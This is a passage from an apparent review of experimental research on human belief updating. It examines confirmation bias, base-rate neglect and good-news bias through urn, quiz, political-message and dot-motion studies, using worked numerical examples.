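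Yet participants looked conservative when judged only by their average beliefs. When they had seen equal numbers of black and white balls, they answered close to 50%, as they should. After every other combination, their average answer was nearer to 50% than Bayes' rule prescribes. A hypothetical person with weights like those Charness and Dave estimated shows how both results can hold. She gives the first ball a weight of 0.8, confirming balls 1.1, disconfirming balls 0.5 and her prior 0.75. The urns contain red and blue balls in ratios of 7:3 and 3:7.

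| Balls drawn | Bayes' rule | Invented person |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 70% | 66.3% |
| Red, red | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| Red, red, red | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| Red, blue | 50% | 52.1% |
| Red, red, blue | 70% | 65.9% |

She gives confirming balls more than twice the weight of disconfirming ones, but base-rate neglect repeatedly moves her belief back towards even odds, and only the fourth row shows any sign that she favours the red urn. A study that reports only average beliefs can therefore miss the bias entirely.

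The Even players deviated less from Bayes' rule than the Odd players. They under-reacted less and showed less confirmation bias, although they too gave extra weight to confirming balls. Charness and Dave found this improvement whether the better-paying white urn was likely or unlikely. Simply hoping for that urn should have improved the players' judgements only when the balls favoured it, so Charness and Dave concluded that people with something at stake had paid closer attention.

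A follow-up experiment dropped the games and paid players directly according to the urn. Players then seemed less conservative but more prone to confirmation bias. Replacing the original games with different ones made no substantial difference. A change of setting can evidently reduce one error while increasing the other, which is another reason to estimate them separately.

Two doubts remain about the size of the effect. First, random errors in stated beliefs would also produce both weights above 1 and the combination of base-rate neglect with extra weight on confirming balls. Second, in six draws from a 7:3 urn, about 87% of the balls that confirm a Bayesian's belief also repeat the colour just drawn, compared with about 14% of the balls that disconfirm it. Anyone who reads too much into runs of one colour, as most of Gonzalez-Fernandez's participants did, will therefore seem to give confirming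 balls too much weight.

### A model of misreading

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, worked out where such a bias would lead over a long series of signals. The person in their model starts at 50% and, without knowing it, misreads each disconfirming signal as confirming with probability q. She then applies Bayes' rule correctly to what she thinks she saw. In their example, a teacher who has begun to think that Marta is smarter than Bart may take Bart's next good answer as further evidence that Marta is smarter.

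Whether such a person eventually finds the truth depends on q and on the accuracy of the signals. Suppose that the balls come from the red urn, that signals are 70% accurate, and that she currently favours the blue urn. Three balls in ten are blue, and she reads them correctly. Seven in ten are red, and she misreads a share q of them. She therefore perceives a blue ball with probability

0.3 + 0.7q

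A person with a mistaken belief may misread a ball that contradicts it, with probability q. If she is more likely than not to read a ball as supporting her belief, the average ball strengthens her mistake. When signals are 70% accurate, this happens once q exceeds about 0.29. For signals of accuracy θ, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2θ), which is about 0.17 at 60% accuracy and 0.375 at 80%. Weak evidence is more dangerous because a lower rate of misreading is enough to make it strengthen a mistaken belief.

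Above the threshold, permanent error is possible but not certain. With 70% accurate signals and q at 0.4, someone who starts at 50% has about a 13% chance of growing ever more certain of the wrong urn as she sees more balls. Below the threshold, she always settles on the right urn eventually. More evidence is therefore sure to correct the error only when the bias is mild.

Rabin and Schrag also showed that the person will on average be overconfident, because some of the evidence she remembers as supporting her hypothesis actually opposed it. If the evidence she perceived was mixed, her favoured hypothesis may even be the less likely one. Suppose q is 0.4 and she thinks she saw red, red, red, blue, blue. She is 70% sure of the red urn. An observer who knows about her bias would trust the first red ball and both blue ones, but would suspect that either of the other reds was a misread blue,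 and would put the red urn at only 46%. Benjamin points out that such a reversal requires a severe bias and an unusual mixture of perceived signals, so it should seldom happen. The model also implies, less expectedly, that people who have recently changed their minds are likely to be underconfident, because until lately they were misreading the evidence for the view they now hold.

The model fits some results of the ball experiments but not others. It predicts the updates in the wrong direction that Pitz and others observed after contrary balls. However, Benjamin considers it implausible that people literally misperceive a ball's colour. The model also cannot produce the over-reaction to confirming balls in Charness and Dave's data, because it assumes that people give those balls exactly their proper weight. Liu (2024), in *Essays on Information and Non-Bayesian Beliefs*, objects that people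 generally update in the right direction and differ mainly in how far they go. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Chan and colleagues, in which roughly 27% of updates went the wrong way, although that total does not show whether contrary signals caused more of these updates than confirming ones.

Benjamin recounts that Pouget, Sauvagnat and Villeneuve (2017) tested the model outside the laboratory, on stock analysts, treating a company's quarterly earnings surprises as signals. Analysts were less likely to revise their annual forecast in the direction of the latest surprise when earlier surprises had pointed the other way. Misreading the latest surprise would have this effect, but analysts also learn a great deal about a company besides its earnings, and, unlike in the urn experiments, there is no known correct weight for each surprise.

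### How many signals people miss or misread

Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2017) estimated q in *Signal perception and belief updating*. They added a second parameter, p, for the probability that a person misses a signal altogether, whether or not it agrees with her beliefs. The experiment involved 157 students in Rotterdam and a wheel covered in unknown proportions of yellow and brown. In each of three rounds, a student spun the wheel three times and announced the colours. Participants chose between bets before the first round and after each round. Some choices were between a bet on the proportion of brown and a bet on a card from a small deck. Others were between two ranges of proportions, such as at most 12% brown or more than 12%.

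The researchers inferred people's beliefs about the wheel from these choices, and then worked out from the change in belief how many brown and yellow spins each person had in effect taken in. They estimated that people acted as if they missed 65% of the spins and misread 17% of the remaining ones that went against their belief. By these estimates, someone who expects mostly brown and sees ten spins of each colour would take in only seven, 3.5 of each. She would then misread about 0.6 of the yellow spins as brown, which leaves about 4.1 brown and 2.9 yellow. The balanced sample of twenty would slightly strengthen her belief, but missing the other thirteen spins would be a much larger error.

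When signals are 70% accurate, a wrong belief tends to strengthen only if the misreading rate is above 29%. At a rate of 17%, a mistaken person would still correct herself, at about two fifths of the speed of someone who read every signal correctly. Missing 65% of all signals would slow her further, but she would still move towards the truth because she would miss agreeable and contrary signals alike. A misreading rate of 17% would keep her from correcting herself only if the signals were less than about 60% accurate.

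This comparison is rough because it combines results from two different designs. The wheel could have almost any proportion of brown, whereas Rabin and Schrag's person chooses between two possibilities, and Aydogan and colleagues inferred beliefs from bets instead of asking for them. Their parameter p also mixes two errors, because in their model someone who neglects her prior looks like someone who has perceived too many signals. Base-rate neglect would therefore lower the estimate of p and hide some conservatism. The 17% is also a group average, and the group may include people who misread nothing and others who are over the threshold.

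### Numbers that disappear from the screen

Memory and attention could also produce unequal weighting. Goette, Han and Leung (2020), in *Information Overload and Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 260 students in Bonn. The students saw whole numbers from 1 to 8 instead of balls. A "high" computer produced larger numbers more often, with probabilities rising from 8% for a 1 to 18% for an 8, and a "low" computer had the same probabilities in reverse. In each of twelve rounds, students saw five numbers together, stated a belief about which computer had produced them, and then had 30 seconds to see up to seven more. For half of the students, each new number replaced the last. Each of them had a partner who saw the same numbers at the same moments, but whose earlier numbers stayed on the screen.

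The two groups differed when the new numbers should have made a student change sides. Among 152 such matched pairs, 36.8% of students whose numbers vanished failed to switch, compared with 27.6% of those who could still see them. In the 549 pairs in which nobody should have switched, 5.5% and 5.8% did, respectively. The regressions showed the same pattern. Students whose numbers vanished ended up 0.164 log odds closer to their earlier view than their partners did after seeing numbers that challenged it, but the difference was small and not statistically distinguishable from zero when the numbers supported it.

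Goette and colleagues conclude that overload strengthens confirmation bias. They build on Leung's theory that a person who can process only one of two signals will use the first if it supports her view and otherwise save her effort for the second. Because students were randomly assigned, the effect of overload on how they responded to contrary evidence is convincing, but it is less clear that they had a confirmation bias for overload to strengthen. Students whose numbers stayed visible fell short of Bayes' rule by about 0.8 log odds after supportive numbers and by only about 0.3 after challenging ones. If supportive and challenging numbers were equally strong on average, ordinary conservatism of 0.56 in both directions and a pull of 0.26 back towards 50% would produce these shortfalls without any biased weighting.

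The answer scale may also have hidden some of the response to supportive numbers. Students stated their beliefs in steps of five percentage points, so the scale could not register changes above 95% or below 5%. After all twelve numbers, about a quarter of correct beliefs would have been in those ranges, where a student who over-reacted to supportive numbers would have looked the same as one who responded correctly.

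### Larger moves on contrary evidence

Some experiments find that people revise their estimates more after evidence against their belief than after evidence for it. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, 2022) reported an online study in which 151 people guessed which of two boxes eight coloured beads came from. The boxes held the two colours in ratios of 90:10, 60:40 or 51:49. Participants gave an estimate before the first bead and after each one, and the beads already drawn stayed in view. The researchers paired mirror-image sequences, so that the same beads appeared once with most of the majority colour early and once with most of it late.

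Participants ended up more confident in the true box when the beads favouring it came late. They also changed their log odds less after beads that agreed with their belief than after beads that contradicted it. A second study of 91 people repeated the main results, but this difference in updating was clear only among the 34 who had scored high on a questionnaire about unusual beliefs. It was not clear among the 57 who had scored low, and the difference between the two groups was uncertain.

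These results contradict biased weighting less directly than they seem to, because Ashinoff and colleagues measured the whole change in log odds. If a person gives her prior a weight below 1, her prior log odds shrink with every bead, whatever its colour. This reduces the effect of a confirming bead and adds to the effect of a disconfirming one. The researchers illustrated this by simulating a person who gives her prior a weight of 0.88 and beads of either colour from the 60:40 boxes a weight of 0.51. If she is 84.5% confident, a confirming bead leaves her confidence unchanged, while a disconfirming bead lowers it to 78.3%, almost exactly as far as Bayes' rule would. Her confidence will also never get much above 85%, however many confirming beads she sees in a row.

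A person could therefore give confirming beads more weight than disconfirming ones and still change their estimate more after disconfirming ones. The model that best fitted the data had one weight for the prior and one for each mixture of beads, so it could not represent a difference in weight between confirming and disconfirming beads. The study is good evidence of base-rate neglect but does not settle whether biased weighting exists.

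The two errors do differ in whether early or late balls count for more. Suppose the balls drawn from one of the 7:3 urns are red, red, blue, blue. The correct probability that it is the red urn is 50%. Someone who gives the first ball and confirming balls a weight of 0.8 and disconfirming ones 0.4 finishes at 66%, a primacy effect. Someone who weighs the balls correctly but gives her prior a weight of 0.8 finishes at 37%, a recency effect. Benjamin finds primacy effects in most of the sequential-sample experiments that looked for them, which favours biased weighting. Coutts (2017) found a related effect, with recurring signals counting for more if they had been frequent earlier. But Ashinoff and colleagues found recency effects with longer sequences and carefully balanced orders. Primacy is only indirect evidence of biased weighting, because people who tire or lose interest will also give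 the later balls too little weight.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because studies define confirmation bias differently. Liu gave 183 people both politically charged and neutral questions and found that they favoured conclusions they liked and also conclusions they already thought probable, with large differences between individuals. Liu calls the second tendency unmotivated confirmation bias, and models it as a person multiplying the correct posterior odds by a factor that favours the initially likelier answer, whichever way the signal points. This is equivalent to exaggerating the prior rather than weighting signals unevenly, and Benjamin would describe it as d above 1. Gonzalez-Fernandez, who found almost no confirmation bias, used another definition. Neither result settles whether people give confirming balls more weight than disconfirming ones.

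The experiments also differ in what the beliefs are about. Charness and Dave found the bias in beliefs about urns, but Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues (2014) did not find it when people judged their own abilities or looks. In those two studies, the signals were good or bad news as well as confirming or disconfirming, and researchers need to separate the effects of each before the null results can count against the bias.

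The way a task presents the evidence probably matters too. Pitz found the bias when people could see their last answer, but almost none when they could not. Goette, Han and Leung showed students in both groups their previous choices as the default. This may have made all the students reluctant to change their answers, but it cannot explain why the bias was worse when the numbers disappeared from view. DuCharme and Peterson used numbers from bell curves, and Ashinoff and colleagues kept all the beads in view. Any two of these studies differ in more than one way, so comparing them cannot show which feature is responsible. The strongest evidence comes from changing a feature within a single experiment, but even that evidence is disputed for the effect of displaying the previous answer.

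People's confidence in their starting belief can itself affect how much they update. Chan and colleagues found in 2025 that students were more confident in the prior, and updated less, when they had up to 30 seconds to study the grid of squares than when it flashed by. All of them did the quick version first, so fatigue may have contributed. If confidence lowers the weight people give to every signal, they will respond less to each new ball as agreeable evidence accumulates, and a contrary ball will move them less late in a sequence than early. An experimenter who looked only at contrary balls could easily mistake this for a bias against them.

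*Fooling Yourself* (2026) introduces an uninformative signal that could help to separate these explanations. Participants solve the same updating problem either with coloured balls or with clues in a story about two suspects. Some signals, such as a white ball that is equally likely to come from either urn or a clue that mentions neither suspect, carry no information, and participants know this. The likelihood ratio is 1, so participants should not change their estimates. Conservatism would also leave the estimates unchanged, and base-rate neglect would pull them back towards 50%. If a white ball makes participants more confident in the urn they already favour, they must be either exaggerating their prior or seeing support where there is none.

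## Separating confirming news from good news

People often believe what they would like to be true, so a signal that confirms a belief is often welcome too. For example, a high mark pleases a student who already thinks she did well, and it also confirms her belief. If she gives it more weight than she would have given a low mark, the cause could be biased weighting or good-news bias, which means changing a belief more in response to welcome signals than to unwelcome ones. The two are easier to separate when good news contradicts a belief, as when a man who suspects he has a tumour gets the clear scan he hoped for. Biased weighting would lead him to discount the scan, while good-news bias would lead him to give it extra weight.

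An example with invented numbers illustrates the same point. An optimist thinks she has a 70% chance of having scored in the top half of a test, and a pessimist thinks she has a 30% chance. Each then receives a signal that is right 75% of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. In the last two rows of the table, the person weights the kind of signal she favours by 0.8 and the other kind by 0.4.

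| How the person responds | Optimist: good / bad news | Pessimist: good / bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 87.5% / 43.8% | 56.3% / 12.5% |
| Biased weighting | 84.9% / 60.1% | 39.9% / 15.1% |
| Good-news bias | 84.9% / 60.1% | 50.8% / 21.6% |

The optimist gives the same answers under confirmation bias and good-news bias, so only the pessimist's answers can distinguish the two. Benjamin models good-news bias with the same kind of equation as biased weighting, but applies the extra weights to good and bad news instead of confirming and disconfirming signals. A researcher whose sample includes both optimists and pessimists can put both pairs of labels into one regression. If everyone expects what they hope for, the two pairs coincide and no regression can separate them.

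Optimists and pessimists may differ in more than their priors, so researchers may prefer to assign the prior themselves and pay participants more if a particular urn is in use. They can also repeat the task, with the same prior and equally strong signals, on a topic participants have no feelings about, such as a robot's score or a random number. If people still respond unequally to the two kinds of signal in the neutral task, their wishes cannot be the reason.

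### Intelligence and looks

Möbius, Niederle, Niehaus and Rosenblat ran one of the earliest of these experiments. As Benjamin describes it, participants took an IQ test and stated the probability that they had scored in the top half. They then received four signals, each right 75% of the time, and updated their answer after each. The estimated weight was 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad news, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.03. The weight on the prior was 0.98, so participants showed practically no base-rate neglect.

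Both weights are far below 1, so people underreact to all news, and the gap between the weights is small compared with that underreaction. Someone with these weights who starts at 50% would move to 57% after good news and 45% after bad, whereas Bayes' rule gives 75% and 25%. Two good signals and two bad ones would leave her at about 55%, when they should leave her at 50%. Möbius and colleagues explain both errors with a model in which a person enjoys thinking well of herself but makes worse decisions if her beliefs are wrong. In the model, she does best by discounting bad news more than good news, and then discounting all news to limit the harm that this bias does to her decisions.

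For the control, participants judged a robot's score instead of their own, starting from a probability within a few points of what they had believed about themselves. The researchers preferred a sample limited to participants who had updated at least once in the right direction and never in the wrong one. These participants were less conservative about the robot than about themselves, and they weighted good and bad signals equally. In the full sample, people gave more weight to signals in the robot's favour, which wishful thinking can hardly explain. *Managing Self-Confidence*, the published version of the study, describes both conservatism and asymmetry as "substantially less pronounced" in the control, which fits the evidence better than saying the asymmetry vanished. Wishes probably account for some, but perhaps not all, of the gap between 0.27 and 0.17.

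In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) studied participants' beliefs about their own intelligence and beauty. Participants followed Bayes' rule more closely after good news. After bad news they took little account of how strong the signal was, and their answers were much harder to predict. In a neutral control, the direction of the signal made no difference. However, Benjamin finds the asymmetry only for beauty when he looks at the two traits separately. The two best-known studies supporting good-news bias therefore have conflicting results on intelligence, the only trait both examined.

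Neither study found biased weighting, so biased weighting is unlikely to explain the good-news bias they report. Eil and Rao suggested that good-news bias might instead look like confirmation bias, because people like to have guessed correctly and so may welcome any signal that supports their guess. When Eil and Rao examined good and bad news separately, they found little sign that people favoured confirming signals, but their data were noisy. Benjamin doubts their suggestion because the evidence for biased weighting is, on the whole, stronger than the evidence for good-news bias.

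### The same asymmetry with dice

A single neutral control can mislead if people respond unequally to signals for reasons unrelated to what they want to be true, so Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, used several controls. The study recruited 326 participants at New York University and asked them to judge the chances of four events. Two events depended on dice. The third was whether the participant had guessed the temperature in New York on a past day to within five degrees, and the fourth was whether they had scored in the top 15% on a quiz of maths and English. About 30% of participants judged a randomly chosen partner's quiz score instead of their own. Before each event, participants drew a token from a bag that gave them an even chance of winning $80 if the event had happened.

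After stating a prior, each participant received three signals. In each, a cartoon gremlin reported either that the event had happened or that it had not. Two of the three gremlins always told the truth and the third always lied, so a signal from a randomly chosen gremlin was right two thirds of the time.

| Event | Weight on "it happened" | Weight on "it did not" |
|---|---|---|
| Own quiz score | 0.59 | 0.83 |
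| Partner's quiz score | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Temperature | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Easier dice event | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Harder dice event | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The gap between the two weights was about the same whether or not participants had money or pride at stake. The weights were 0.59 and 0.78 across all events where they did, and 0.58 and 0.81 across those where they had neither. The first two rows alone would suggest that people are too hard on themselves, since participants gave extra weight to bad news about their own score but not about a partner's. But the gap is larger in the dice rows, and the $80 prize made no difference to it.

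Coutts offers a partial explanation. The events were unlikely, so 63% of the signals were negative, and people seemed to discount whichever kind they had seen less often. Among participants who received one positive and two negative signals in all, the weights in the final round were 0.31 for a positive signal and 0.97 for a negative one. Among those who received two positive signals and one negative, they were 0.86 and 0.56. When the less frequent signal came last, it contradicted the two before it, so discounting it looks very much like confirmation bias, although Coutts relates the discounting to the earlier signals and not to the stated prior. If good signals were more common, the same tendency would look like good-news bias. It does not readily explain the results of Möbius and colleagues or Eil and Rao, whose good and bad signals were about equally common.

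### Ten pounds on one urn

The experiment in Barron's *Belief updating* asked participants about urns, so their pride was not at stake. In two of the three groups, participants received £10 if the mainly blue urn was in use and 10p if the mainly red one was, which made a blue ball good news and a red ball bad news. The third group received 10p either way. The assigned priors were symmetrical around 50%, so blue and red balls confirmed participants' beliefs equally often. Confirmation bias would therefore have raised or lowered the average weights on both colours together, whereas a difference between the weights on good and bad news would have suggested an effect of the money.

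No group showed such a difference, and the average weights were close to 1. Barron also compared answers without a regression, by matching people who had the same prior and equally strong evidence but different amounts of money at stake. None of the 45 comparisons within and between the groups was statistically significant. Most individuals' weights on the two colours were close together, so the averages don't seem to result from optimists and pessimists cancelling each other out.

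Paying more for one urn creates a problem. Someone who will win £10 if the urn is blue may understate the probability of blue so that she earns something for accuracy if it turns out to be red. Such hedging could hide a good-news bias. Barron gave the two groups with £10 at stake identical payments but made the chance to hedge obvious to only one of them. That group reported lower probabilities for blue, but after correcting for hedging, the two groups' answers were similar. Coutts addressed hedging by paying either the $80 prize or the reward for accuracy, but never both. Since the two methods led to the same conclusion, hedging probably does not explain the absence of a good-news bias.

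### Benjamin's count and what has changed since

In the 2018 draft of his chapter, which appeared in 2019, Benjamin counted eleven economics experiments on good-news bias. Three, by Möbius and colleagues, by Eil and Rao, and by Charness and Dave, found that people drew stronger conclusions from good news. Another three, by Ertac, by Coutts and by Kuhnen, found that people drew stronger conclusions from bad news, though Kuhnen's result held only when the outcomes were losses. The remaining five, including an early version of Barron's, found no asymmetry.

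Later work and closer reading change the count. The published version of Coutts's study found the same asymmetry for dice as for matters people cared about, so it belongs with the studies that found no effect of wishes. Coutts also notes that Buser and colleagues, whose study Benjamin lists among the null results, found a good-news asymmetry once they included updates in the wrong direction. Charness and Dave attributed the better judgements of players with money at stake to closer attention. By contrast, Kieren and Weber (2020), in *Expectation Formation under Uninformative Signals*, found that 641 online participants revised their beliefs more after good news about an investment than after bad news.

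No single feature of the designs accounts for the disagreement. Coutts used a quiz task much like the IQ task of Möbius and colleagues, with signals that were 67% accurate instead of 75%, but found the opposite asymmetry. Differences in priors do not explain the disagreement either, since three of the studies that Benjamin lists controlled for them and reached three different conclusions. Barron points out that experiments in which only money is at stake have mostly found no asymmetry, while those about people's own qualities are divided. Good-news bias may therefore depend on people's pride being at stake, though studies have not found it consistently even then.

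### Messages that should change nothing

General conservatism makes good-news bias hard to detect, because when people barely respond to any signal, their responses to good and bad news can differ only slightly. Researchers can avoid this problem by using uninformative signals, which have a likelihood ratio of 1, like the white ball in *Fooling Yourself*. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, created such signals for political questions, on which people already hold beliefs that the experimenter cannot assign.

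One question gave the US murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, 54 per million, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants first gave a median guess, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A participant who guessed 60, for example, then saw either a message saying the answer was greater than 60 or one saying it was less. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and the participant estimated how likely it was to have come from True News.

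She believes there is a 50% chance that the answer is above 60, in which case True News would send "greater than 60", and a 50% chance that it is below 60, in which case Fake News would send the same message. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1, so the message gives her no information about the source. Biased weighting and conservatism change the exponent on the likelihood ratio, but 1 raised to any power is 1. Base-rate neglect changes how she uses the prior, but equally for both messages. None of these errors can make her trust one message more than the other.

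The 897 participants who preferred one of the two main parties nevertheless rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that did not (standard error 0.6 points). Someone who would otherwise say 50% would therefore answer about 54.5% for a message that suited their party and 45.5% for one that did not, as if the message had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for or against True News. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics and larger among strong partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with a new sample and found the same pattern.

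This is better evidence of bias than the urn experiments provide, but it is less clear that wishes cause the bias. Thaler inferred what people wanted to believe from the party they preferred, but party preference is also related to what people already believe. A Republican who guesses 60 thinks that the murder rate rose under Obama. The message "greater than 60" agrees with that opinion, even though it carries no information about the source. She might trust the message because it fits her opinion, not because she wants it to be true. The design rules out biased weighting in the sense of equation (8.1), but not this looser form of confirmation bias.

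The same doubt applies to another of Thaler's findings. Participants trusted Fake News 6.0 points more than True News on the political topics. Fake News always told people who had guessed too high that the answer was even higher, and people who had guessed too low that it was even lower. Thaler reasons that past wishful thinking had caused the wrong guesses and that the same wishes made people believe the false messages. But people might also prefer messages that push them further in the direction they already lean. The effect was absent on neutral topics, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because few people have an opinion about neutral topics such as the latitude of the centre of the country.

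Kieren and Weber randomly assigned whether an uninformative signal was pleasant or unpleasant. Their participants watched ten payoffs from an investment and estimated after each one how likely the investment was to be of the good type. The good type gave the high payoff 50% of the time, the middle one 30% and the low one 20%. The bad type reversed the chances of high and low but kept the middle payoff at 30%, which gave that payoff a likelihood ratio of 1. In half the design the payoffs were +5, +1 and −3, and in the other half +3, −1 and −5, so the uninformative middle payoff was a small gain for some people and a small loss for others.

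People changed their estimates after 68% of these middle payoffs, becoming more optimistic on average after a small gain and more pessimistic after a small loss. The average change was 2.21 percentage points, compared with 7.45 after payoffs that did carry information. The random assignment makes clear that the sign of the payoff caused the difference. Participants took the small loss as a bad sign, though someone guided by her wishes would have ignored it. They seem to have mistaken how pleasant a payoff was for evidence about the investment. The effect was stronger among people who could put money into the investment than among those who only stated their beliefs.

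Confirmation bias does not explain these changes in belief either. Participants who thought the investment was probably good changed their beliefs only slightly after a small gain but a lot after a small loss, and those who thought it was probably bad did the reverse. Kieren and Weber suggest that people compared each payoff with what they expected. Base-rate neglect would also contribute, since someone who thought the investment was 80% likely to be good, and gave that prior a weight of 0.9, would lower her estimate by 2.3 percentage points after an uninformative signal. The regressions allowed for base-rate neglect, but noise in the reported beliefs makes its effect hard to remove completely.

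### Car theft, Parkinson's disease and other misfortunes

Psychologists and neuroscientists have mostly studied good-news bias with a different task, and almost all of them report finding it. Sharot, Korn and Dolan introduced the task in 2011. As Benjamin describes it, they presented people with 80 misfortunes, such as having a car stolen or developing Parkinson's disease, and asked them to estimate their chance of experiencing each one. They then told them how common each one was in the population and asked again. If the population figure was lower than a person's estimate, the researchers counted it as good news. People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad.

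Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that flaws in the method had produced this result. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that it survived once they dealt with those flaws. Benjamin separately objects that good and bad news were not randomly assigned. People received good news if their estimates had been too high and bad news if they had been too low. People who are optimistic about an event may also be surer of their estimates, which would give them reason to respond weakly to bad news even without any bias against it.

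The population figure is also a poor guide to what counts as good news for a particular person. Suppose a woman has sound reasons to think her odds of some illness are half the average. She believes the average risk is 40%, so she puts her own at 25%. She then learns that the average is 30%, which is good news, and she correctly lowers her own estimate to about 18%. But because 30% is higher than her first estimate of 25%, the researchers would count it as bad news and record that she moved in the wrong direction. If many people think their risk is below average, such errors will make a group of perfect reasoners seem to resist bad news.

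In 2015, Kuzmanovic, Jefferson and Vogeley invented the population figures they gave participants, so that chance decided whether the news was good or bad. Each figure was the participant's own estimate plus or minus a random number. People still changed their estimates more after good news, which answers the objection that different kinds of people had received the two kinds of news. Experimental economists generally object to deceiving participants, and Benjamin suggests presenting genuine figures from different sources instead.

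However, random assignment does not make good and bad news equally strong. For a person who says 20%, a figure of 10% is further away in log odds than a figure of 30%. If she always moved halfway to the new figure in log odds, she would drop 5.7 percentage points on the good news and rise only 4.7 on the bad. Random assignment also does not prevent people from confusing average risk with personal risk, unless researchers also ask them what they think the average is.

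Sampling error can produce large apparent gaps as well. Wiswall and Zafar (2015) told 495 students what 30-year-olds earned. Students who had guessed too low raised their own expected earnings by $347 for every $1,000 of error, while those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by $159. A difference that large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.327).

Even a flawless version of the misfortune task would mix the effects of wishes and prior beliefs. Someone who estimates her risk of Parkinson's disease at 20% already expects to avoid it, so news that her risk is lower both pleases her and confirms what she expects. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking about misfortunes that people consider more likely than not, because good news would then contradict their expectations.

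## Weighing further evidence after committing to an answer

Some neuroscientists test for confirmation bias with drifting dots, discs at various angles or strings of numbers, to keep people's wishes out of the experiment. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues point out in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020) that people are unlikely to care which way dots are moving. A trial also takes only a few seconds, so one person can complete hundreds, enough for researchers to estimate how much weight that person gives to evidence, not just the average for a group.

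In most of these experiments, participants see some evidence, commit to one of two answers, see more evidence and then give a final judgement based on all the evidence. Researchers test whether participants give the later evidence more weight when it agrees with the answer they committed to. One disadvantage compared with urn tasks is that people perceive faint motion less reliably than the colour of a ball, so the researcher knows what was on the screen but not what the participant saw.

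### Two clouds of dots

Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, tested ten people with two clouds of dots, each visible for three quarters of a second. Most of the dots moved at random, but some drifted together in a direction close to a reference line. After the first cloud, participants said whether the drift was clockwise or anticlockwise of the line. They then saw the second cloud, which had its own direction, and set a pointer to the average direction of the two. They saw every cloud for the same length of time, so they could not choose their evidence, unlike participants in the free-viewing part of *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*.

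The researchers described the final answers with an equation:

final estimate = w1 × first direction + w2 × second direction + random error

They estimated how much weight participants gave each cloud, separately for trials in which the second direction lay on the side the participant had chosen and trials in which it lay on the other side. An accurate participant would weight the two clouds equally in both cases. Participants instead gave the second cloud more weight when it was consistent with their choice than when it was not. They also gave consistent second clouds more weight than first clouds, and inconsistent ones less. The researchers found the same pattern in older data from 21 people who saw eight numbers, judged whether their average was above or below 50, saw eight more and estimated the average of all sixteen.

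### Why an unbiased observer can look biased

Comparing people's final answers with what was on the screen can make an even-handed person look biased. Suppose the first cloud moves along the reference line, at 0°, and the direction a participant perceives varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 10°. She chooses "clockwise" whenever the motion looks clockwise to her, and on those trials it looks 8° clockwise on average. She then gives each cloud a weight of one half. The table shows her average answers after she has chosen "clockwise", with anticlockwise angles as negative numbers.

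| Second cloud | Average of the two directions on screen | Her average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 10° | 14° |
| 10° | 5° | 9° |
| −10° | −5° | −1° |
| −20° | −10° | −6° |

All her answers are 4° too far towards the side she chose, because the same noise affected both her choice and her final estimate. A researcher who enters the first cloud as 0° has to attribute her whole answer to the second. For second clouds at 10° and −10°, the researcher would calculate a weight of 0.9 for motion consistent with her choice and 0.1 for inconsistent motion, although she gave both a weight of 0.5.

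To remove this artefact, Talluri and colleagues measured each participant's noise from her clockwise-or-anticlockwise choices. They then replaced the first direction shown on the screen with the range of directions she could have perceived given her choice, cutting off the part of the noise distribution on the side she had rejected. In the example, this gives the first cloud an average value of 8° in the equation, and both weights come out at 0.5.

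This correction depends on measuring the noise accurately, so the researchers added a check that doesn't require that measurement. In the table, changing the second cloud from 10° to 20° moves the answer by 5°, and so does changing it from −10° to −20°, because the artefact adds the same 4° throughout. The researchers therefore held the first direction constant and tested how well they could use the final answers to tell apart second clouds that differed by 10°. They could do this better on the chosen side. The bias was modest: in one version of the analysis, the average difference was 0.04 on an index that runs from 0.5 (no discrimination) to 1 (perfect discrimination). Noisier answers after inconsistent motion would also lower the index, but the fitted equation allowed for different amounts of noise and still gave unequal weights.

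They also simulated people whose perceptual noise carried over from the first cloud to the second, and people who moved every final answer a fixed distance towards their choice. Neither simulated group showed the difference in discrimination. The fixed shift still described the final answers well overall, and some participants may have both shifted their answers and weighed the second cloud unequally.

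The sample was small. Of sixteen recruits, two did not finish, and the researchers excluded four whose estimates barely followed the dots. They also left out the two most conflicting pairs of directions, 20° one way followed by 20° the other, which made the two directions correlate at about 0.19. A participant who noticed this correlation had a slight reason to expect the second direction to agree with the first. The correlation cannot explain the result with numbers, where the second sequence was independent of the first, but that result rests on only about 75 trials per person.

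### Choosing reduces the weight of all later evidence

On a third of the trials in the dots experiment, participants pressed a button after the first cloud without judging its direction. They learned whether they had to judge it only once it had disappeared, so they had reason to watch it equally carefully on every trial. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, compared these trials with those that required a choice, and made the same comparison for the numbers task.

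When people made no choice, they gave the second batch of evidence more weight than the first. After a choice, they gave the second batch less weight and the first batch more, so that the first counted for more than the second. The two weights added up to almost the same total in both conditions, which may be why the final estimates followed the true averages about equally well.

Like conservatism, this loss of weight affects evidence of every kind, so it is not confirmation bias. But it may be related to confirmation bias, since people who lost more sensitivity overall also showed a larger gap between how they weighed consistent and inconsistent evidence. Pitz and his colleagues suggested that people dislike lowering a number they have committed to, but participants here had no earlier number to protect. They first chose a side and only later gave an angle or an average, yet the choice still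 changed how they used later evidence.

### Confidence in the first answer

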